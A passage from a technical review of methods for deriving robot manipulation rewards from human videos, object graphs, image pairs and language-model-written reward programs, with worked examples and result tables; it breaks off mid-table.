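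Other groups keep the single demonstration but add goals that it doesn't contain. In *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (2026), one policy trains in two sets of simulations at once. One set rewards it for closely following the human example, and the other rewards it only for reaching randomly shifted goals. The policy should then keep the person's technique and still handle situations the video never showed. *HandMimicX* (2026) describes a policy that learns to move the object to arbitrary poses, starting from the hand's first contact with the object in a single video. Distillation then produces a policy that works with the limited observations of a real robot.

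A reward that follows a recorded path also inherits the errors in the recording. If the tracker puts a bottle 2 cm too far left, a robot that copies the true motion perfectly will lose reward at every step. *EgoEngine* (2026) ends a simulated attempt when the object strays too far from its recorded path, and it allows more deviation when the path comes from video than when it comes from exact measurements. The allowance has to be at least as large as the typical tracking error, which limits how precise a task the robot can learn this way. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) rewards the robot for matching 3D flow, the movement of points in space, instead of a single pose.

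Some researchers use the object's path without any reward. *VidAct* takes the path from an ordinary video, picks a grasp in simulation and works out how the gripper has to move to carry the object along it. These motions are then used to train an image policy. This is much simpler than reinforcement learning as long as the gripper holds the object firmly throughout, but it isn't obvious how the method could tip up a plate that the robot can't yet grasp.

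## How is task progress learned from graphs of objects in many videos?

The rewards in the previous section score a robot against the object's path in one video, and sometimes against its timing. Two hundred videos of people pushing a cube onto a marker don't provide a single path to copy, because the cubes start in different places and people move at different speeds. But in every video the hand reaches the cube, then the cube moves, then it stops on the marker. A network that can estimate from a scene how far this sequence has progressed can score a robot in a scene that none of the videos shows. Researchers trained such networks first on whole images and later on graphs of objects, both with a training rule called *temporal cycle-consistency*.

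### Lining up videos without labels

*Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to align videos of the same action without labels showing which frames correspond. The network turns each frame into an embedding. For a frame in video A, the method finds the frame in video B with the nearest embedding, then finds the frame in A whose embedding is nearest to that of the B frame. If that is the frame it started from, the match is cycle-consistent, and training adjusts the network to make more matches cycle-consistent.

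Picking a single nearest frame is all or nothing. A small change to the network usually leaves the choice as it was, which gives training no direction. The method therefore uses a *soft match*, an average of all the embeddings in B in which the closer ones count for more. Write aₜ for the embedding of frame t in A and bₖ for that of frame k in B. The soft match is

b̃ = Σₖ αₖ · bₖ, with αₖ = exp(−‖aₜ − bₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖aₜ − bⱼ‖²)

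On the way back, each frame k of A gets a probability βₖ from the same formula, with b̃ in place of aₜ and A's frames in place of B's. The expected frame number is μ = Σₖ βₖ · k, and the loss for the starting frame is (μ − t)², so an error of one frame gives a much smaller loss than an error of ten.

Suppose videos A and B have three frames each, and the network embeds each frame as a single number. It places A's frames, numbered 0 to 2, at 0, 1 and 2, and B's frames at 0, 1.1 and 2. The trip starts from A's middle frame.

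| Step | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to B's frames | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | |
| Weight of each frame in B | 0.213 | 0.574 | 0.213 | soft match at 1.057 |
| Squared distance from 1.057 to A's frames | 1.118 | 0.003 | 0.889 | |
| Probability of each frame in A | 0.188 | 0.575 | 0.237 | expected frame 1.049 |

The round trip started at frame 1 and ended at 1.049, so the loss is 0.049², or about 0.002. A's first frame has a larger loss, about 0.2. Its soft match is at 0.277, because an average over all of B's frames can't fall exactly on the edge, and it returns to frame 0.443 instead of 0. Dividing the squared distances by a small number, called the temperature, makes the nearest frame dominate the average. At a temperature of 0.1, all three losses fall below a millionth.

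The network can't get a low loss by giving every frame the same embedding. All the weights would then be equal, so every trip would end at frame 1 on average, and the first and last frames would each have a loss of 1. To do better, the network has to separate early frames from late ones using features that appear in both videos. The colour of one person's sleeve doesn't help, because it appears only in A.

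The loss checks frame numbers in A but never in B, so it would be exactly the same if the network put B's frames at 2, 1.1 and 0, with B running backwards. This usually doesn't happen because one network embeds both videos, and the start of one tends to look more like the start of the other than like the other's end. *Learning by Aligning Videos in Time* (2021) describes cycle-consistency as a local alignment of individual frames. It instead aligns whole sequences with dynamic time warping, a classical method that stretches one sequence onto another while keeping the order. Training with warping alone can produce meaningless embeddings, so the method needs an extra term to prevent that.

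### Distance to the goal as a reward

Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, turned these embeddings into a reward for robots. They trained an image network with cycle-consistency on videos of different bodies doing one task, then fixed it and scored each new image by its distance from the end of the task:

r = −(1/κ) · ‖g(I) − z_goal‖²

Here g is the trained network, I is the current image, and z_goal is the average embedding of the videos' last frames. The scale κ is the average distance between the videos' first frames and the goal, which keeps the reward in a range that suits reinforcement learning. In the three-frame example both videos end at 2, so z_goal = 2. With κ = 4, the squared distance from start to goal, the reward is −1 at the start, −0.25 at A's middle frame, about −0.2 at B's, and 0 at the end.

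Unlike the rewards in HuDOR and Human2Sim2Robot, this reward doesn't depend on a clock, so a robot that pauses doesn't fall behind. It also accepts different strategies. In an example from Zakka and colleagues, the task is to put five pens in a cup. A person may scoop them all up at once, while a two-fingered gripper has to move them one at a time. A frame-by-frame reference taken from the person would penalize the gripper throughout.

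But cycle-consistency doesn't guarantee that the distance to the goal shrinks as the task advances. Suppose the network puts the three frames of both videos at 0, 5 and 2. The frames are well separated and the average loss is only about 0.001, but the middle frame is 3 from the goal while the first is 2 from it, so the reward would fall halfway through a perfect attempt. Zakka and colleagues therefore justify using the distance empirically. In their plots, the learned reward closely followed the true reward on both successful and failed attempts. They tested the reward only in simulation, partly on bodies that the videos didn't include.

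The other weakness is that the network takes the whole image as input. If the table, lighting or objects in the robot's scene differ from those in the training videos, the embedding can be far from z_goal even when the robot succeeds.

### From images to boxes

*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) kept the training rule and the form of the reward but changed the network's input. Its method, GraphIRL, uses a detector to draw rectangles around the things in the image, then discards the image. The detector was pretrained on a large set of YouTube footage and finds hands as well as objects.

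Each rectangle becomes a list of numbers containing the coordinates of two opposite corners, then the distances from its centre to the centre of every rectangle in the frame, including itself. Suppose a frame contains a hand, a cube and a goal marker, all centred on pixel row 120, at columns 80, 120 and 320. If the cube's rectangle is 40 pixels on each side, its list is (100, 100, 140, 140, 40, 0, 200), where the last three numbers are its distances to the hand, itself and the marker.

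The rectangles are the nodes of a scene graph, a description of the scene as objects and the relations between them. Kumar and colleagues connect every node to every other, so nobody has to say in advance which objects affect each other. The network that reads the graph is an *interaction network*, a design that researchers had used to predict how physical objects move. It has three small parts. One processes each object alone, one processes each pair of objects, and one combines the results:

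f(oᵢ) = h_out( h_self(oᵢ) + Σⱼ h_pair(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

The sum is over all the other objects j. For the cube, the network applies h_pair to cube and hand and to cube and marker, then adds both outputs to the cube's own output. With three objects, h_pair runs six times. The embedding of the whole scene is the average of the three f values, a list of 128 numbers. Cycle-consistency then trains all the parts together on pairs of videos, just as it would for images.

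The reward is again the scaled negative squared distance to the goal, r = −(1/c) · ‖g(o) − z_goal‖², where o is now the set of boxes and g is the interaction network. The goal embedding z_goal comes from the final frames of the videos, and c is the average distance between first and last frames.

Because the lists hold both corner coordinates and distances between centres, the network can use either absolute position or position relative to another object. As in the cup example, only videos with different layouts can show which one the task requires. Kumar and colleagues varied the goal position in the videos they filmed. The Push videos, which came from an earlier project, all have the marker in one place, so they are consistent with using either kind of position.

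### Results on Reach, Push and Peg in Box

Kumar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks, all with videos of people and an xArm robot. In Reach, the gripper has to get to a red disc. In Push, it has to move a cube to a goal, and in Peg in Box, it has to bring a peg tied to it into a box without hitting the sides. They used 256 videos for Reach, 198 for Push and 162 for Peg in Box. The Reach videos showed 18 different markers, and the Peg in Box videos showed 4 different objects. The videos averaged under five seconds each, so the footage comes to about 19 minutes for Reach and 13 for Peg in Box.

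The robot learned in simulation from two cameras, and its policy then ran on a real arm for 15 attempts per task. The comparison includes a hand-written reward, the squared distance from the object to the goal (or from the gripper to the goal in Reach). Each number is a success rate.

| Task | Hand-written, simulated | GraphIRL, simulated | XIRL, simulated | Hand-written, real | GraphIRL, real | XIRL, real |
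|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Push | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Peg in Box | similar to GraphIRL | similar to hand-written | failed | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

On the real robot, GraphIRL had a higher success rate than the hand-written reward on Push, 0.60 to 0.47. Each method had 15 attempts per task, and GraphIRL succeeded two more times on Push and one fewer time on each of Reach and Peg in Box. These differences are too small to rank the methods, though Kumar and colleagues conclude that their policies were more successful than those from hand-written rewards. It is more useful to know that the two methods performed about equally well, since GraphIRL didn't need anyone to write a formula for the task.

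GraphIRL may have done much better than the hand-written reward on simulated Push because its graph includes the gripper as a node, so its reward can rise as the gripper approaches the cube. The hand-written reward depends only on the cube and the goal, so until the cube moves, it is the same wherever the gripper is. In a different simulated pushing task, where the goal moved between attempts, the hand-written reward did better, reaching 0.61 while GraphIRL reached 0.46. One possible reason is that GraphIRL had learned from the same 198 videos, in which the marker was fixed.

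GraphIRL beat XIRL by a wide margin in every comparison, and the reward curves show why. XIRL gave low rewards even to successful attempts because the simulated scene looked so different from the human videos. GraphIRL's reward rose as the cube approached the goal and stayed flat in a failed attempt in which the cube never moved forward. In an attempt where the peg hit the table, the reward climbed until the collision and then stopped rising. In a failed Reach attempt, however, the reward climbed almost steadily as the gripper got closer to the goal, and it ended lower than in a successful attempt only because the gripper never quite got there.

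Kumar and colleagues tested two parts of the design on Push, with shorter training. Replacing the interaction network with an ordinary network, which received all the boxes as one long list, cut the success rate from 0.80 to 0.61. Using fewer videos did less harm:

| Share of the 198 videos | Success rate on Push |
|---|---|
| 25% (49 videos) | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

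The results with 25% of the videos varied much more between training runs than the other results did, so how well a small set of videos works may depend on chance.

The detector ran only on the human videos. During reinforcement learning, the program computed the boxes from the exact object positions in the simulator. A robot learning in the real world would have to compute its reward from detected boxes, which may contain errors, and these experiments don't test that. The trained policy runs on camera images and needs neither boxes nor a reward.

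### What boxes leave out

Red and blue blocks of the same size have the same boxes, so if the task is to put the red block on the marker, GraphIRL's reward is equally high for putting the blue one there. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *VIRL* that, among earlier methods, rewards from images get worse in unfamiliar scenes, while rewards from graphs capture where things are but not what they look like.

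The method also gives every node of the graph visual features. An image network turns each detected object into a list of numbers, and a graph network then combines the objects. The networks are trained both to align the videos in time, as before, and to reconstruct the objects in the scene from the embedding. With alignment alone, the embedding could lose anything that doesn't help match frames between videos, so reconstruction is added to make it keep information about each object. The reward is the distance between the embeddings of the current frame and the goal frame.

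Huang and colleagues tested *VIRL* on a simulated sweeping benchmark and a robot pushing task. They report that it coped with tasks that need fine visual detail and that its policy had the highest success rate in their real-robot tests. *VIRL* also aims to provide rewards for task variants that no video showed. Adding appearance back could restore some of the sensitivity to unfamiliar scenes that boxes had removed, though Huang and colleagues report robust results in unseen domains. How much sensitivity returns depends on how well the image network's features carry over to new objects.

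### Weighting the objects that move

A plain average counts a bowl that nobody touches as much as the shoe that the robot is carrying. *GORDON*, by Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, replaces it with a weighted average. Its graph is similar to GraphIRL's: each node holds an object's class and its box, in two or three dimensions, and each edge holds the distance between two boxes. After a graph network has processed the nodes, object i gets the weight

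wᵢ = (1 + (α − 1) · activeᵢ) · (1 − robotᵢ)

With α = 2, as in the experiments, an object that has moved has a weight of 2, an object that hasn't has a weight of 1, and the robot has a weight of 0. If a scene has a robot, a box and two shoes, and only the first shoe has moved, that shoe gets half of the total weight, compared with a quarter in a plain average over the four nodes.

An object becomes active when its centre moves by more than 0.5% of the diagonal of its bounding box within 40 frames. For a shoe with a 30 cm diagonal, that is 1.5 mm. The program smooths the signal over time to keep jittery detections from switching an object on. Once active, an object stays active until the attempt ends. Otherwise a shoe that has reached the box would become inactive, although its position still shows how much of the task is complete, as Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues explain in *Graph-Based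 Reward Learning and Automatic Subtask Discovery for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, an earlier workshop version of the work.

Training combines cycle-consistency with a *reconstruction loss*, as VIRL's does. A small decoder predicts every object's class and box from the embedding alone, and the loss grows with its errors. Protopapa and colleagues tested the two losses by scoring recorded successes and failures on a task with two shoes and a box. All rewards are negative, so a failed attempt should get a larger total penalty than a successful one. The failures' total penalty was about 1.6 times that of the successes with both losses, 1.25 times with cycle-consistency alone, and 1.2 times with reconstruction alone.

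The reward is the negative distance to the average goal embedding, this time not squared, plus a *terminal bonus*. A small classifier, trained on the learned embeddings, estimates the probability that the task is complete. Its positive examples are the last 3% of frames in each demonstration, and its negative examples are the rest. The robot gets the bonus of 5 points whenever this probability passes a threshold, which is chosen for each task on held-out data.

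### Splitting long tasks where the reward jumps

Over a long task, the learned reward tends to rise in steps. The graph leaves out the robot, so it doesn't change while the arm moves from one object to the next. When the box opens or a shoe goes in, the graph changes quickly and the reward jumps. *GORDON* uses these jumps to divide the task into segments. It rescales all the demonstrations to the same length, finds the frames where the slope of the reward changes sharply, and splits the task there, so the number of segments doesn't have to be set in advance.

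Each stage has its own embedding network, reward and policy, because a reward for the whole task gives little guidance on any one stage. While the robot is placing the first shoe, for example, a whole-task reward would also reward moving the second. When the robot finishes a stage, a motion planner moves the arm to the starting position of the next policy. Protopapa and colleagues train each policy from slightly disturbed starting positions because the previous stage won't always end in exactly the same way.

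In plots of three long tasks, the cuts fell close to the stage boundaries the simulator recorded. The number of cuts depends on which jumps count as sharp. In the workshop version, the reward curve for the shoe task showed eight phases, including reaching for each shoe and lifting it. The later version split the same task into three phases: opening the box, placing the first shoe and placing the second.

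On four long tasks, Protopapa and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of hand-written reward, a single one for the whole task and a separate one for each stage. The staged version switched between policies in the same way as their method. They also compared their method with published figures for RoboHorizon, a system in which a language model splits the task and writes the rewards.

| Task | Staged hand-written rewards | RoboHorizon | *GORDON* |
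|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 62.5% | 48.2% | 95.0% |
| Put two shoes in a box | 68.7% | 31.2% | 81.5% |
| Take two shoes out of a box | 41.2% | 36.5% | 56.2% |
| Empty a container | 23.8% | 40.5% | 64.8% |
| Average | 49.0% | 39.1% | 74.4% |

GraphIRL, XIRL and the single hand-written reward scored 0% on all four tasks. GraphIRL failed mostly because its reward didn't split the tasks into stages. In the task of putting two shoes in a box, its policy opened the box in 60% of attempts but never placed a shoe. The policy trained on the single hand-written reward, which was computed from exact simulator data, opened the box in 96% of attempts and also placed nothing. Nobody tested GraphIRL's reward with the task split into stages, so the 0% doesn't measure the quality of its embedding. The comparison with staged hand-written rewards, 74.4% against 49.0%, is fairer, but the hand-written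 version's results varied so much across its five training runs that the gap on the shoe tasks could be partly luck. RoboHorizon's figures come from the original versions of the tasks in another simulator.

On two short three-dimensional tasks, which need no splitting, *GORDON* succeeded in 92.5% and 98.8% of attempts, compared with 3.8% and 0% for GraphIRL. The hand-written reward reached 100% on both.

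All of this happened in simulation. People recorded the demonstrations, 25 for each three-dimensional task, by steering a simulated robot by remote control, so the demonstrator and the learner had the same body. The simulator also supplied the boxes, object classes and robot labels. Protopapa and colleagues added artificial noise to the boxes, but they used no detector, human videos or real robot. GraphIRL performed worse in this comparison, but its reward came from real videos of people.

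### Why closeness to the goal is not completion

Protopapa and colleagues trained each stage of the two-shoe task with different rewards to see what the terminal bonus contributes. The last column shows the success rate when the three policies run in sequence.

| Reward | Open box | First shoe | Second shoe | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distance, no bonus | 86.4% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
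| Exact bonus only | 98.8% | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned distance and exact bonus | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| Learned distance and learned bonus | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Staged hand-written reward | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 68.7% |

The exact bonus comes from the simulator, which has perfect information about whether a stage is complete.

A reward based on distance alone is enough for the robot to learn to open the box, but almost never to place a shoe. A shoe held just above its place in the box has nearly the same bounding box as a shoe resting there, so their embeddings are close together. Suppose the held shoe scores −0.1 at each step and the placed shoe −0.02. Letting go gains the robot only 0.08 per step, and it loses more than that if the shoe bounces or tips over, so holding on is reasonable. The bonus raises the gain to 5.08 per step, which makes letting go worth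 the risk.

The average goal embedding adds to the problem because it may not match any correct arrangement. If the shoes end up on the left of the box in some demonstrations and on the right in others, the average may match neither. A correct finish then scores below zero, and an unfinished scene between the two arrangements could score just as well.

The bonus doesn't work alone either. With only the exact bonus, the robot never learned to place the second shoe, presumably because it never did so by chance and so never received any reward. The robot needs the distance to guide it near the goal and the bonus to learn to finish.

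The learned bonus did better than the exact one, but one unlucky training run could account for most of the gap. The exact bonus averaged 80% with a spread of 44.7 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure produce. The learned bonus may have a weakness that this test doesn't cover. Its classifier's negative examples are earlier frames of successful demonstrations, so it has never been trained on a robot's near-misses, such as a shoe balanced on the rim.

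*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem differently, for rewards computed from images. The method cuts one successful video into short overlapping clips and gives each clip a progress value between 0 and 1, based on its place in the video. It then finds the clip that best matches the robot's last five frames. The robot earns a point only if the match is strong enough and the clip's progress value is higher than any the robot has reached so far. Holding a shoe above the box would therefore earn nothing after the first moment. SimToolReal's reward, described earlier, also rewards only new progress towards a goal.

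On nine simulated tasks, this reward worked better than a version that directly rewarded similarity to the video. Yang and colleagues also scored one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. Four other models that estimate progress gave the failed attempt between 82% and 97% as much reward as the successful one, while RARM gave it 50%. Without the check on the strength of the match, RARM gave the failed attempt 1.89 times as much reward as the successful one. This is a single pair of attempts, but it suggests that a robot could easily collect reward by failing in a way that looks like progress. RARM works on pixels, and it is an open question whether its check could replace a terminal bonus in a reward computed from object graphs.

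Measures of progress also assume that a task moves in one direction. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns progress from the time between frames of videos without action labels, has trouble with frequent back-and-forth motion. For a goal-distance reward, the extreme case is a task that ends where it began, such as shaking a bottle and putting it back. The first and last frames have the same boxes, so a robot that does nothing starts with the highest possible score. With the activity weights in *GORDON*, the two scenes differ if there are other objects on the table, because the bottle counts double once it has moved. But nudging the bottle a couple of millimetres would also double its weight, so the robot could skip the shaking.

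## How is the desired change specified when no demonstration matches the scene?

An object-following reward needs a video of nearly the same scene, and a goal-distance reward needs many videos of the same task. Someone who wants a robot to open an unfamiliar microwave or set a cup beside a plate in a new kitchen may have neither. The desired change must then come from another source, such as an instruction, a pair of pictures of a different microwave, a program, or a prediction of how the objects in front of the robot should move.

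### Judging a change from two images

A picture of the finished task can specify the goal without a demonstration, but it also fixes the position of the robot's arm and of every object irrelevant to the task. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated robot such pictures and scored it by the pixel difference between the picture and its own camera image. It did about as well as a robot moving at random, because it tried to copy the arm's position in the picture and left the objects alone.

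LOReL is an early example of a reward that compares the scene before and after. A network receives the image from the start of the attempt, s₀, the current image, s, and an instruction, l. It outputs a number, R(s₀, s, l), between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the change from the first image to the current one carries out the instruction. For "open the drawer", any drawer position can count as success if the drawer was further in at the start.

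The training data came from 3,000 attempts by a real robot at a desk with two drawers and a cabinet. Another project had recorded them while its robot was still learning, so many achieved nothing useful. Crowd workers watched the recordings and described each one as a command, such as "pull the drawer out". A positive example for the network is a frame from near the start of a recording, a frame from near its end, and the command that describes it. Some negative examples pair a command with frames from a recording that has a different description. Others use the right frames and command but swap the order of the frames.

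The swapped pairs made a large difference. Nair and colleagues trained the network with and without them and gave the real robot ten attempts per instruction.

| Instruction | With swapped pairs | Without swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% |
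| Average | 66% | 36% |

Without swapped pairs, the network can separate most positive examples from negative ones by which object appears disturbed, since the negatives mostly concern other objects. Opening a drawer and closing it disturb the same object, so only the order of the frames distinguishes them. The swapped pairs made no difference to the two reaching tasks, in which no object has to move. Those two tasks also show that LOReL is not strictly object-centric, because its score depends on whole images that include the arm.

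Nair and colleagues used this score for planning rather than to train a policy. They trained a second network to predict future camera images from the robot's actions, sampled many action sequences, and scored each predicted outcome with LOReL. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence. In simulation, this approach succeeded on 56% of attempts with the original commands and 46% when volunteers had reworded them, for example from "turn faucet left" to "spin nozzle left". A language model already trained on ordinary text allowed the system to relate the two phrasings.

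The score depends on two images, so it ignores everything that happens between them. Nair and colleagues give "close the drawer slowly" as an example of an instruction LOReL can't represent, since a slammed drawer ends up in the same place. If a task ends where it began, the images show no change to judge.

### Subtracting one picture from another

An instruction can be replaced by two pictures of someone else's object, one before the change and one after. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, tried this with networks that other researchers had already trained on large image collections, so nobody had to train a reward. Let ψ be such a network, which turns an image into an embedding. The user supplies pictures G₀ and G_f, for instance a closed and an open microwave from the internet. The robot has its first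 image X₀ and its current image Xₜ. The score is

similarity( ψ(Xₜ) − ψ(X₀), ψ(G_f) − ψ(G₀) )

Subtraction helps because most of the difference between two kitchens has nothing to do with the microwave door. Imagine an embedding of only two numbers, where the first reflects the look of the kitchen and the second how far the door is open. The internet pictures of the closed and open microwave are at (8, 0) and (8, 6), and the robot's kitchen starts at (1, 0). If the robot opens its door fully, its embedding moves to (1, 6), which reduces its distance from the picture of the open microwave only from 9.2 to 7. But the change from closed to open is (0, 6) in both kitchens.

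For goals given as pictures, Cui and colleagues got the best results by measuring similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two changes. A cosine ignores length, so in the two-number example, a door opened by a crack gives a change of (0, 1), which points the same way as (0, 6) and already gets the top score. In real embeddings, the direction of the change usually keeps shifting as the door opens, but the formula does not require the change to be complete.

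Cui and colleagues tested the score by using it to rank frames recorded in a simulated kitchen, then counting how many of the top 25 showed the finished task. With CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, the results depended heavily on how the user specified the goal.

| Form of the goal | Share of the top 25 frames that showed the finished task |
|---|---|
| Pictures from the same simulated kitchen | 90.8% |
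| Pictures from the internet | 60.7% |
| Hand drawings | 41.9% |
| Text | 9.8% |
| Random choice of frames | 11.4% |

Text goals did no better than chance, even though CLIP was trained to place matching images and captions close together. On real videos of people opening things, CLIP with picture goals did only slightly better than chance, while two networks trained on far fewer images did substantially better.

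Cui and colleagues also used the score as a reward, labeling recorded attempts of mixed quality with it and training a policy to prefer the higher-scoring ones. With well-matched goal images, the policy reached 91% of an expert's performance, while a policy that imitated all the recordings equally reached 81%.

The score is sensitive to anything that blocks the view, so Cui and colleagues often had to remove the robot's arm from the picture. It also works only if the object looks different afterwards, as an open microwave does. The method can't handle tasks defined by where things are, such as moving a cup from one side of a plate to the other, because the cup looks the same in both places.

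More recent models can judge an attempt from a video and an instruction. RoboReward (2026) is a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) with 8 billion parameters. It was trained on rated robot videos and scores each attempt from 1 to 5. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* tests it on a simulated microwave task. Robots learned better from these scores than from a reward given only for success, but worse than from any of the rewards that gave feedback at every step. A single score at the end doesn't show which part of the attempt went wrong.

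### Writing the reward as a program

A language model can also write the reward as a short program that takes object positions as input. The function below is an example for placing a cup beside a plate. Positions are in metres, with x running along the table and z pointing up. The cup is 9 cm tall, and `dist` gives the distance between two points.

```python
def reward(cup_base, cup_rim, plate, gripper):
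    target_base = plate + np.array([-0.10, 0.0, 0.0])
    target_rim = target_base + np.array([0.0, 0.0, 0.09])
    gap = (dist(cup_base, target_base) + dist(cup_rim, target_rim)) / 2
    reach = dist(gripper, cup_rim)
    placed = gap < 0.01 and reach > 0.05
    return -gap - 0.2 * reach + 5.0 * placed
```

In the earlier cup example, the plate is at the 80 cm mark of the robot's scene and the cup starts at 20 cm. The first line puts the target at 70 cm, so with the gripper at the rim the reward starts at −0.5 and rises to −0.25 once the robot has carried the cup to 45 cm. The second point, on the rim, keeps the cup upright, because if the base were on target but the rim pointed sideways, the gap would be about 6 cm. The bonus requires the gripper to be more than 5 cm away, because otherwise the robot could get it while still holding the cup.

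A reward written this way must still use an absolute position, a displacement or a relation to the plate, but the choice is visible in the code. If the first line were `cup_start + np.array([0.30, 0.0, 0.0])`, the robot would learn to reproduce the demonstrated displacement. A person can read and correct that line much more easily than an embedding. The line also has to specify details that "beside" leaves open, such as which side of the plate and how far away, and the language model may choose differently from what the user had in mind.

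Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation*, had GPT-4o write such programs for a real robot arm. Their software marks numbered points on the camera image, at the ends of each movable object and across fixed surfaces such as a shoe rack. Given this image and an instruction, GPT-4o writes code that calculates where the points on one object should go relative to the others. The full reward combines terms for moving the gripper towards the object and moving the points in the right direction, a bonus for staying near the target, and penalties for dropping the object or pressing too hard. The team then trains a policy in a simulated copy of the scene, which takes about five minutes.

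After the robot acts, GPT-4o receives a new image along with the earlier images and programs, and either writes the reward for the next step or marks the task as finished. In one task, the robot has to put a pair of shoes on a rack blocked by a shoe box. The first program rewards pushing the box aside, and later ones reward placing each shoe.

Patel and colleagues also tested whether points are a better output for the model than poses. In the pose version, GPT-4o gave an object's final position and three rotation angles instead of the final positions of its points. They ran both versions with targets set by people as well. Each cell gives the number of successes in ten attempts on the real robot.

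| Task | People set the points | People set the pose | GPT-4o set the points | GPT-4o set the pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a shoe on a rack | 8 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Push a shoe next to its pair | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Push a book into line | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Turn a book on a shelf | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

When people set the targets, the two formats did about equally well, with 31 successes against 30, so the policy can learn from either. When GPT-4o set them, points led to 26 successes and the other format to 10. GPT-4o handled rotations badly when it had to give them as angles, but with points it could describe a turn as a few new positions. An attempt counted as a success if the points were on average within 5 cm of their targets, which is a fairly loose standard for placing a cup next to a plate.

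GPT-4o sometimes chose the wrong points, or used only one of an object's four, which left the object badly aligned. The cup program would have the same fault if it used the base and ignored the rim. Many of the other failures came from grasps that differed between the simulator and the real robot, not from the reward. With the same reward, the shoe-pushing policy succeeded in 2 of 10 real attempts when friction, mass and other properties were held fixed during training in simulation, and in 7 of 10 when they were varied randomly.

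Errors accumulate over a sequence of programs. In the shoe-box task, the robot moved the box in 8 of 10 trials, placed the first shoe in 5, and placed both in 4. VoxPoser, an earlier system in which a language model writes code for a motion planner, reached the same stages in 5, 1 and 0 trials, although Patel and colleagues gave it the exact object positions and the whole plan in advance. Their own system tries to move only one object at a time, and it needs a video of every object from all sides to build the simulated copy.

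### Taking the goal from the first and last frames of a video

Videos can show what people usually do with objects, which a language model would otherwise have to guess. *Video2Policy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from short clips of everyday actions in a public dataset. Vision programs build a 3D model of each object from a single frame, estimate its size, and track its position and orientation. GPT-4o then receives the clip's caption, the object poses in the first and last frames, and the difference between them. It writes code for a simulated version of the task, including a rule for placing the objects, a test for success and a reward.

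The difference between the first and last poses describes the scene change in numbers instead of images. For the original cup demonstration, those numbers fit a goal defined by absolute position, by displacement or by relation to the plate equally well. A caption such as "putting a cup next to a plate" favours the relation to the plate. The caption therefore supplies information that would otherwise require a second demonstration, as long as the model reads it correctly. The choice of goal matters because Ye and colleagues place the objects at random on the simulated table.

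The first version of a reward often trains the robot badly, so the system improves it in rounds. GPT-4o writes eight rewards, the simulator trains a policy with each, and GPT-4o writes new versions based on the best reward and the training records. During training, passing the success test has 100 times the weight of the rest of the reward. GPT-4o also writes that test, so if it misreads the video, the test and the reward could be wrong in the same way, and the mistake would not show up in the training records.

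Ye and colleagues reconstructed more than 100 clips covering nine tasks, and added three videos of their own showing harder behaviour. The learned policies succeeded in 88% of simulated attempts on average. They then trained a single policy on camera images from successful attempts. It succeeded in 75% of simulated attempts on ten new videos of the same behaviour and in 47% of attempts on a real robot. The drop to 47% reflects every difference between simulation and reality, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the rewards themselves.

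Reading only the first and last frames loses the motion in between. Ye and colleagues give the example of throwing, where the object's start and end positions don't show that it flew, so they rely on the task description to make GPT-4o add a reward for speed. A description that left out the throw would probably produce a reward for carrying the object to the same spot.

### Generating the object's path from the robot's own scene

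A network can use the robot's own camera image to predict the path objects should take, rather than their final positions. The robot then follows a path that already fits its scene. Some researchers have generated whole videos for this purpose, but generated video contains distortions that mislead a reward. *GENFLOWRL* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates only the paths of points on the object.

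Their network is a video generator that they retrained on point tracks. It receives the first image, the starting positions of the points and a text description, and produces the points' paths over 100 frames. The training data were 12,000 recordings of ten simulated tasks by three bodies, two robot arms and a floating sphere that stood in for a human hand. The reward reduces each path to HuDOR's two quantities, average displacement and rotation, which Yu and colleagues together call δ-flow. With T_R for the robot's object and T_G for the generated path at the same step, the matching score is

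R_δ = 1 − clip( (T_R − T_G)² / C, 0, 1 )

The constant C sets how large an error brings the score down to zero, and `clip` stops it from going any lower.

This score is only one part of the reward, which goes up in stages:

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Gripper moving towards the object, at distance d (in metres) | 0.25 · (1 − tanh(10·d)) |
| Object grasped or touched | 0.25 |
| Moving the object | 0.25 + 0.75 · R_δ |
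| Task complete | 1 |

At 10 cm from the object, the robot earns about 0.06 per step. Once it has grasped the object, it earns at least 0.25, and following the generated path closely raises this to almost 1. The last row comes from a condition on the object's state that someone has written for each task, such as a cabinet door being open by 10 cm, and not from the generated path. The path therefore guides the robot towards a goal that a person has already defined.

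Yu and colleagues compared their policies with Im2Flow2Act, which uses the same kind of generated paths but learns by imitation, without practice on the task. The table gives both systems' success rates in simulation when they worked from a text description.

| Task | Im2Flow2Act | GenFlowRL |
|---|---|---|
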